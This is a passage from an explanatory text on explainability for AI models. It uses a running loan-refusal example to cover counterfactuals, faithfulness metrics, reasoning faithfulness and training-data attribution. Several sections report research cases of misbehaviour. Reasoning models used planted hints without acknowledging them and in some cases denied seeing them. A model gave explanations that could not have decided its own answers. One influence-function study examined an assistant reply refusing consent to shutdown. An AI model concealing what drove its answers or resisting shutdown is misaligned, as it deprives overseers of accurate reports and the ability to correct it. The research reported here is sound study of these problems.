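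At the third bank, no single change would help the applicant. She would score 0.8 with a long history, 0.6 with no missed payments, and 0.9 with another postcode. Two pairs of changes would work. A long history and no missed payments would lower her score to 0.2, and a long history and another postcode would lower it to 0.3. The bank could report only the first pair and still be telling the truth. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

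To find one automatically, they search for an altered input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance between x and x′

The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. The distance term keeps the changes small, and the choice of distance measure strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a below-average predicted score, the search with a simple distance measure raised the grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With a measure that accounted for how much each input normally varies, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

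Their results also illustrate the warning about protected attributes. Models trained on the data tend to be biased against black students. In their five examples, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed both the exam score and the student's race to white, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. Someone who saw only the white students' explanations could have concluded that race played no part, although the same network made all five predictions.

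Applying this to a language model means rewriting text, and a small edit can produce an unrealistic application, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Wachter and colleagues stress that the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original. Whoever makes the edit therefore has to check that it changed only what they intended and that the result is realistic.

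### What models leave out of their own explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) distinguishes three forms of explanation that a language model can give on request: chain-of-thought reasoning, lists of important words, and counterfactuals. When a model writes "with a longer credit history I would have approved this", it has usually not processed the altered application, so the sentence is a prediction about its own behaviour. An auditor can test the prediction by running the model on the altered application.

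Reasons are harder to test because there is usually no list of true reasons to compare them with, so researchers plant a cause themselves. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did the best-known early work of this kind. According to Agarwal and colleagues, one of the 2023 experiments reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always came first. The models then chose wrong answers more often and changed their explanations to match. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) says that, in this early work, text suggesting an answer also shifted the models' outputs but never appeared in their reasoning.

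Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation would probably satisfy a reader who saw only that one.

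Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the model's chain of thought instead of the question. They cut it short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on that text. In the loan example, an auditor could delete the sentences about credit history from the model's reasoning and see whether the model still refuses the loan. A refusal would suggest that those sentences were unnecessary, but it wouldn't prove them false, since a model could settle on an answer early and still describe its grounds correctly.

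Reasoning models also have this problem, even though they do much of their work in long written chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave them hints about the answer and found that they used hints without acknowledging them in their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint although their answers demonstrably relied on it.

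It is hard to say how often this happens, because the rate depends on how a study decides whether reasoning acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same outputs. A language model acting as a judge rated 69.7% of them as faithful, while a classifier that combined text patterns with another language model rated 82.6% as faithful. For hints that relied on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two classifiers differed by 43 percentage points. But they ranked the models in much the same order, so such studies are better at comparing models than at giving an absolute rate. *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their answers, though it measured this only by keywords.

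Planted hints give strong evidence because the researcher knows that the hint changed the answer, but they test for only one cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even so, if the model leaves out the postcode, that omission may matter most to the third bank's applicant.

Tests that use hints also have less to measure as models improve, because fewer models fall for the hints. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. The problem has persisted with newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain of thought had become less informative in GPT-6 Astra.

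### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. The test is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Suppose the third bank's model gives "short credit history" as its reason. An observer who believed it would expect the model to approve an applicant with a long history and the same missed payments and postcode. But the model would refuse the applicant, with a score of 0.8, so the test would count this against the explanation.

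The experiment used cases from seven datasets, each describing a person or situation, on matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The model under test answered a yes-or-no question about a case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then received a similar case from the same dataset, usually a real one, that differed in at most two features. It predicted the first model's answer for this new case, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025.

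The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of a predictor's mistakes that the explanation corrects. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%, and about a third for the best models. Prediction accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

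The averages hide large differences between subjects. The gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset there was no measurable gain or even a loss. Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, but this explains only some of the remaining errors, not most of them. For one of the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked, the measured gain was 36%, while a perfect predictor could have reached 78%. For the other, the measured gain was 35% and the possible gain was 91%.

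In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was reasonable, but it could not have decided both cases, because the numbers were equal in both.

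In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant features and were not hiding social bias. But if race rarely changed the models' answers in this task, predictors had few chances to be misled about it. A bank would have to repeat the test on its own model and applications.

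It's also possible that any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation. Most of the gain therefore comes from a good guess at why any model would give that answer.

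### Can a language model explain itself at all?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that no such evidence could turn a model's account into a real explanation. When somebody asks a model to explain its output, the software runs the model again to predict more text. He thinks a real explanation would draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output, and the model's account cannot reflect these if the model has no access to them when writing it. He calls these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and he wants chatbots to state this.

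The argument assumes that the model has no access to the internal states behind its decision, which is too strong. Attention gives a transformer access to vectors it computed earlier in the text, so if the explanation follows the decision in the same conversation, some of those states are still available. Whether the model uses them to describe itself accurately is an empirical question. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to a private chain of thought cannot fully explain it.

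Sarkar's examples of real explanations include LIME and SHAP, which can both work from inputs and outputs alone. Their results are tied to the model's behaviour because the auditor runs the model on variants of the input. A self-explanation involves no such procedure, and this is the stronger part of his case. A model can write a perfectly good refusal notice that is entirely false, because nothing in the way it produces the notice prevents this.

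An auditor has to decide how much to conclude from an account that has passed some tests. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes that language models that explain human decisions be credited with only the strongest claim their evidence supports. Predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what produced it are separate achievements. To claim that a model has identified what produced a choice, researchers should state exactly what they are explaining, rule out that the model only makes up plausible reasons, use evidence suited to what they are explaining, and limit the claim to what they tested.

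Wang writes about people's decisions, not about whether a model describes its own computation correctly, but the rule carries over well. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between model families, which serves as a test against a system that only makes up good reasons. The result supports the claim that a model's own explanations contain a little information that other models' explanations lack, but not the claim that the model has reported how it reached its decision. Wang considers the objection that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps somebody understand or contest a decision, and accepts such uses as long as nobody makes the stronger claim that the rationale reports how the decision was reached.

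### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A supplier might also try to defend its model's reasoning by showing that it leads other models to the same answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took chains of thought from one model, used another model to remove any direct statement of the answer, and inserted the rest into other models as if they had generated it. On 100 medical calculation problems, shared reasoning raised the rate at which five models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%.

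The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. One of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, solved 43% of the problems with its own reasoning but only 24% with the reasoning of a much smaller model. The text clearly affects what a model answers, which counts against the idea that chains of thought are mere decoration. But this shows only how the text affects the models that receive it. If three other models refuse the loan after reading the third bank's reasoning, the supplier has shown that the reasoning supports refusal, but the original model may still have refused because of the postcode.

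Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate how clear chains of thought were and how confident they felt in understanding them. The ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy. The comparison covered only four sources of reasoning, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that reasoning that leads other models to the same answer also tends to appeal to people, even when that answer is wrong.

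## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

People's impressions of faithfulness are unreliable, so researchers have devised ways to measure it from the model's outputs. Most of these methods change the input based on the explanation, then check whether the output responds as it should if the explanation is accurate. Two such methods can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so an auditor's report that a bank's explanation "scored well on faithfulness" is not very informative unless it names the measure.

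### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text, proposed two measures for explanations that select part of the input. Call the selected part R, and let f(S) again be the model's score when only the items in S stay as stated:

sufficiency = f(all items) − f(R)

comprehensiveness = f(all items) − f(all items except R)

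Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model receives only the selected part. A low value is good because it means this part is enough to produce the output. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the model receives everything except the selected part. A high value is good because it means the output depended on that part.

Both are easy to work out from the third bank's refusal scores, where the full application scored 0.9:

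| Explanation | Score with only these items | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these items | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| P | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| H and M | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The short credit history explains the refusal better than the missed payments do when judged by sufficiency, but worse when judged by comprehensiveness. Both results follow exactly from the model's scores, so the disagreement is not a measurement error. A short history is enough for a refusal on its own, but removing it changes the score little because the missed payments and the postcode together still produce 0.8. Removing the missed payments lowers the score more, even though they would not lead to a refusal on their own.

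If the bank gives two reasons, H and M together are the best explanation on both measures, so the conflict disappears. Naming all three items would score equally well but tell the applicant almost nothing, so it only makes sense to compare explanations of the same length.

Neither measure uses the size of attribution scores. Infidelity does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat the scores as a prediction of how the output will change:

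infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here x is the input, f(x) is the model's score for it, I is a change to the input, and φ is the list of attribution scores. In the loan example, a change sets some items to their reference values, and φ · I is the sum of those items' attribution scores. Infidelity is the average squared difference between that sum and the actual fall in the refusal score, so lower is better.

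Infidelity depends heavily on which changes the auditor includes. For this loan, the LIME surrogate fitted to the closest variants gave H 0.1, M 0.3 and P 0, while the Shapley values were 0.333, 0.283 and 0.083. If the auditor changes one item at a time, LIME has the lower infidelity, at 0 compared with 0.021 for the Shapley values. If the auditor also changes the items in pairs and all together, weighting all seven changes equally, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, at 0.015 compared with 0.061 for LIME. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. A supplier could therefore often choose changes that make its own method look best.

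### How much they disagree on real text

DeYoung and colleagues applied sufficiency and comprehensiveness to seven datasets, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and factual claims to check. They scored the words in each text three ways, using attention weights, gradients and LIME. They then removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. As a baseline, they did the same with random scores.

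Attention and gradients ranked in opposite orders on the two measures in five of the seven datasets, but the differences in sufficiency behind those reversals were only 0.009 to 0.015. In every dataset, the same method scored best of the three on both measures (LIME in six and gradients in one), so the reversals would not have changed which method an auditor chose.

On the claim-checking dataset, attention did only slightly better than a random baseline on comprehensiveness (0.037 against 0.034) and no better on sufficiency. An explanation that does no better than a random choice of words has failed, even if it scores well on other measures.

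People had also marked the passages in each text that supported the right answer. Of the three methods, attention agreed best with those passages on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. An auditor who judged the methods by agreement with people would often have chosen the one whose selected words mattered least to the output.

### Deleting input and retraining the model

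These measures assume that the score falls after a deletion because the model has lost information it used. But a deletion can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose every application the bank's model saw in training had a sentence about past payments. If an auditor deletes that sentence, the score may change because the application is now unusual, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the change to the missed payments.

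In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that unfamiliar inputs affect explanations as well as the measures that evaluate them. On such inputs, the model's output partly reflects its random weights from before training and its general leaning towards some outputs. They found that some ways of replacing deleted words make the input more unfamiliar than others do, so two auditors who compute "comprehensiveness" with different replacements may get different results.

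Retraining removes this problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). It ranks the parts of every input by their supposed importance, removes the top-ranked share from the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, the gaps in the test data are not unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy falls, the removed parts carried information that the remaining parts could not replace. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and each share removed, to allow for random variation in training.

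However, the retrained model isn't the one that made the original decisions. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about any particular model. This is a serious problem if several inputs carry the same information. Suppose the bank's model relies on the postcode, but an applicant's district is also clear from her employer's name. A model retrained without postcodes can learn the district from the employer and be just as accurate, so ROAR would make the postcode look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if some inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

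ROAR also appears to favour some explanations because their maps of important pixels are smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For three methods, including a version of SHAP, the retrained models kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. For four others, accuracy fell sooner, and those with smooth maps did slightly better. When the researchers smoothed the map from their own method, its result became similar to those of the best two. This is probably because removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out whole patches, while a scattered map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a model can fill the gaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry explanations. An auditor who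 saw only the ROAR results could therefore judge an explanation to be faithful because it is blurry.

The procedure takes a lot of computation even for small image models, because auditors must train new models for every method and every share of input removed. A bank that bought its language model from a supplier could not retrain it this way. Auditors of such models mostly have to delete or replace parts of the input to the finished model, choosing replacements that keep the input realistic.

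### Three choices behind every measure

Better replacements would not settle the dispute over the third bank's loan, where every version of the application is realistic and the scores are exact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer an account of such cases. They describe a faithfulness measure as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of the eight are enough to show how they differ:

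| Measure | Altered inputs | Response that counts in favour | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the selected part remains | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected part is missing | The score falls | One comparison |
| Infidelity | A chosen range of changes | The attribution scores predict the size of each change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, take baseline values | Larger summed attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
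| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random changes to everything outside the top-ranked features | The score hardly moves | Average |

If a supplier doubled all its attribution scores, the faithfulness correlation would stay the same, but infidelity would usually change. Infidelity is therefore the relevant measure if the supplier claims to know the size of each item's effect, and the correlation is relevant if the supplier claims to know only how the effects compare.

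Shanklin and colleagues call two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations for the same output such that a different explanation scores as more faithful on each measure. The loan example meets this definition for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct another example with four features and three lists of attributions, in which a different list scores best on each of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Because one case is enough to meet the definition, rank-non-equivalence shows that the choice of measure can matter, but not how often it does.

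Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring the same thing with imperfect instruments, or the general requirement might leave a detail unspecified that each measure specifies differently. They argue for the last of these. All the measures they examine check a claim against the model's scores, but it is often unclear what an explanation claims. "Short credit history" could mean that a short history is enough for a refusal, which is true at the third bank, or that a longer history would have made a large difference, which is false there.

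The account covers only attributions and selected parts of an input, and it leaves out ROAR because retraining changes the model. It also defines faithfulness in terms of the model's outputs, so someone who wants an explanation of the internal computation could fairly object that it excludes rival ideas of faithfulness from the start.

### A US bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to a procedure for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed it in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a lender can name in a letter, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The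 factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure amounts to using a particular faithfulness measure. To compute it, one replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and records how far the score falls each time. A notice rates well if the score tends to fall further when the group includes more of the factors the notice names. This measure ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the bank's procedure does. One can then ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies that ranking.

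They find a fairly clear answer for the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where she fell short. Both purposes favour comparing her with somebody just above the pass mark. The official commentary on the American rules accepts this comparison, but it also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so the rules support the choice less strongly than the notice's purposes do. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a profile just above the pass mark, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

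How to treat factors that act together is still an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. A record of late payment adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect, giving 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the two largest contributors names late payment and inquiries. But the applicant would gain more from fixing either omitted factor, since a longer history or lower credit use would alone remove all 4 points. And if the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

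Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix that example but fail in others. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit for it. The two rankings also disagree on the third bank's loan. A notice with one reason would give the short history if it followed the Shapley values, although removing the missed payments would lower the score by 0.3 and lengthening the history would lower it by only 0.1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking must justify putting the division of joint effects ahead of telling applicants which correction would help most. They leave the measure's other two choices, what response counts and how to combine the results, for later work.

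### Tests with people

An explanation can do well on all these measures and still be useless to the person who receives it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an image explanation that correctly highlights a breast lesion. The radiologist has already found the lesion, and the explanation does not help her decide what to do about it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the term "utility" for whether an explanation helps somebody achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

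Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguished tests by how closely they resemble real use, as Moshkovitz and colleagues recount. In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanations in a real task, as when loan officers review actual refusals. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's next answer. A functionally grounded test computes a proxy for quality, such as sufficiency, comprehensiveness or infidelity, without involving people.

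Machine-learning researchers rely mostly on proxies. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the model's classifications matched those of Moshkovitz and colleagues in 88% of a sample of 25 papers. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only 35% had used quantitative measures, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

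Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test with 28 volunteers. The participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a related follow-up question. They had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, whatever they believed the right answer to be, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The test used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups made in different ways.

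With the explanations, participants' accuracy barely rose, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by about 15 predictions in 700, but they became much more confident, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the question again, since the phase with explanations came second. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the study is too small to detect small effects reliably.

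The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped most when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where the explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

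They also ran the test with language models as the predictors. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Some of the difference from the human result may arise because the models could decline to guess. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when random yes-or-no guesses would match about half the time. The predictors in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues were also language models, so that experiment is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model, but weaker evidence that people can use it.

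Predicting a model's output is also different from noticing when it is wrong. To test whether explanations help people catch errors, a study has to include wrong outputs and separately record how often people accept right and wrong ones. If loan officers who read explanations accept more of the model's correct recommendations and fewer of its mistakes, the explanations have helped them. If they accept more of both, the explanations have only increased their trust. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) describes the aim for users as appropriate trust and reliance, which sometimes means trusting and relying on the model less.

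Asking people whether they like explanations cannot replace such a test. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76% of respondents said explanation methods had helped at least moderately. The researchers caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond. They also note earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

### Does disagreement discredit the measures?

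Some researchers conclude from this that the measures are not fit for use. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 comparison by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which judged some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Another group doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible aim for networks that process graphs. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that most of these scores have not been shown to predict success at any real task. They propose testing each automated measure against people's performance on a particular task before using it as a substitute.

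The loan example supports Shanklin and colleagues' more favourable view, at least for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both numbers are correct and describe different facts about the model, so the difference between them is no reason to discard the measures. An auditor who knows which claim the bank is making knows which number to use.

But that defence does not cover every disagreement. If a score changes because the model was not trained on text with gaps, or because someone blurred the explanation, the score is a poor measure of what it is meant to capture. These faults call for better replacements and a random baseline.

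Even without faults of this kind, a bank could abuse the freedom to choose a measure. The third bank could cite sufficiency to support a short credit history as the reason for the refusal, or comprehensiveness to support the missed payments. An auditor can prevent this by having the bank state what it is claiming about its reason, and by fixing the measure, the reference values and the length of the explanation before anyone computes a score.

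## Can training examples explain what a model does?

A bank can explain a refusal by pointing to earlier applications rather than to items in the applicant's own. "The model learned this from these past applications" could mean that the model treats them as similar to the new one, that their text matches text the model produced, or that the model would have decided differently if they had not been in its training data. People call all three explanation by example, but only the third is a claim about what caused the output.

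### Similar cases

A similar-case explanation shows known examples that resemble the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model built to provide such explanations. The model compares its internal representation of an input with its representations of the training data and returns the closest matches. The paper summarises the limits of the result as "similarity not causation", meaning that the matches resemble the input but did not necessarily influence the output.

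For the rejected applicant, such a method might return three past applications that the model represents much like hers. A loan officer who sees that the bank was wrong to refuse all three has a reason to review the new refusal. But the examples don't show which shared feature led the method to choose them, and the model might have made the same decision without training on them. If a separate search program picks the similar cases, the explanation is not about the bank's model.

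### Matching the text of an answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a model's whole training data for word sequences that appear in its answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data. The largest of these models has training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the least probable ones, judging probability by how common their tokens are, so it favours long stretches with rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and merges overlapping results. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. A sorted index speeds up the search, which takes about 4.5 seconds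 for an answer of average length.

A match proves that the text was in the training data. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model solved a competition problem, and one step of its calculation appeared word for word in the data. The model may have memorised that step, or it may have learned to calculate from thousands of other examples. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that the output is correct.

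A model can reword what it learned, so the absence of a match is only weak evidence that its output did not come from the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. In longer passages, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

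### Influence functions

Ideally, one would test whether a training example caused an output by retraining the model without that example and comparing the outputs. Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, approximate this comparison without retraining. They estimate how the output would change if the example had counted a little more in training, rather than if it had been removed.

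Training looks for weights that make the average loss (the model's error on its training examples) as small as possible. Giving one example more weight shifts that minimum slightly, and the shift changes the output:

effect of extra weight = −(gradient of the output) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the loss on the example)

The last factor describes how the example pushes on the weights. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse converts the push into a change in the weights. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a small push in that direction moves the weights a long way. The first factor converts the change in the weights into a change in the output.

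Suppose a lending model has one weight, θ, and computes its refusal score as θ times the number of missed payments. It learned from four past decisions. Applicants A and B had each missed one payment and got their loans (a target score of 0), while C and D had each missed two and were refused (a target score of 1). With a loss of ½ × (score − target)², training gives θ = 0.4. The bank refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more, so it refuses a new applicant with two missed payments, who scores 0.8.

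To estimate C's influence on this refusal, one needs three numbers. The gradient of the output is 2, because the new applicant missed two payments. The Hessian is the average of the squared numbers of missed payments, (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. The gradient of the loss on C is (0.8 − 1) × 2 = −0.4. The effect is therefore −2 × (1/2.5) × (−0.4) = 0.32 for each unit of extra weight. C makes up a quarter of the average, so removing it should lower the score by a quarter of 0.32, or 0.08. This model is small enough to check by retraining:

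| Examples removed | Predicted score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| C and D | 0.64 | 0 |

The predictions for single examples are fairly close, and they would be closer if each example were one of thousands. The prediction for C and D together is badly wrong because the method adds up their separate effects. When only C is missing, the model still learns the same thing from D. Removing either example alone doesn't change the decision, but if both were removed, the applicant would have got her loan.

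### Approximations for large models

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, so nobody can compute or invert it directly. One also needs a gradient for every training example considered.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, an approximation that replaces the full Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer called Hal pleads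 with a human crew to stay.

That result is suggestive, but the influence estimates came from a model without the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that the assistant had received. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the training data and considered only the MLP weights. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so a short list of documents will often account for only a small part of an output.

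*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained model as if its output changed linearly with its weights, so that a gradient can represent each training example. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving how the gradients relate to one another. The result is a simple statistical model with a known formula for the effect of leaving out an example. TRAK combines the results from several trained models to reduce the effect of chance. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains that the method relies on the linear approximation being accurate enough near the trained weights.

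TRAK and OLMoTrace can therefore give opposite results for the same document. TRAK can give a high score to a document that shares no phrase with the output, if the document pushed the weights in the same direction, and a low score to one that contains the output word for word.

### Testing the estimates by retraining

The most direct test is to leave out one example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Training is partly random, so one pair of models is not enough. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT2-small, a very small language model by current standards, 2,550 times to measure the effects of removing just 50 examples.

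Park and colleagues proposed a test called the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, typically 100 to 500 times. For each subset, they predict the model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. They then measure how closely the ranking of the predictions matches the ranking of the actual outputs. On this test, influence functions did much worse than TRAK for neural networks. TRAK matched an approach that requires thousands of trained models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

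A third test removes the examples that a method ranks highest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, did this for 50 facts that a small language model had learned in fine-tuning. The data contained 11,522 examples known to state those facts. Each method chose the same number of examples to remove from a total of about 1.56 million:

| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
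|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's selection | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's, as published | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's, with a revised loss | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's, as published | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's, with a revised loss and only the top ten tokens of each example | 28% | 46 |

The examples that state a fact were mostly not the ones the model needed to answer correctly. Yu and colleagues explain that the gradient methods also picked examples that teach a general pattern of answers, such as how to answer questions about one type of relation. Removing EK-FAC's best selection also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by 14 points, so the effect was only partly specific to the 50 facts.

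The revised loss used by Yu and colleagues fixes a weakness in the usual one. When a model predicts a token with 99% probability, the token's gradient under the usual loss is a hundredth of its size under the revised loss, even if the token contains the fact in question. Yu and colleagues also retrained the model with no examples removed, and the retrained models answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average. Without that control, they would have attributed to the removals a 14-point drop that came from chance in training.

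### When simple similarity does as well

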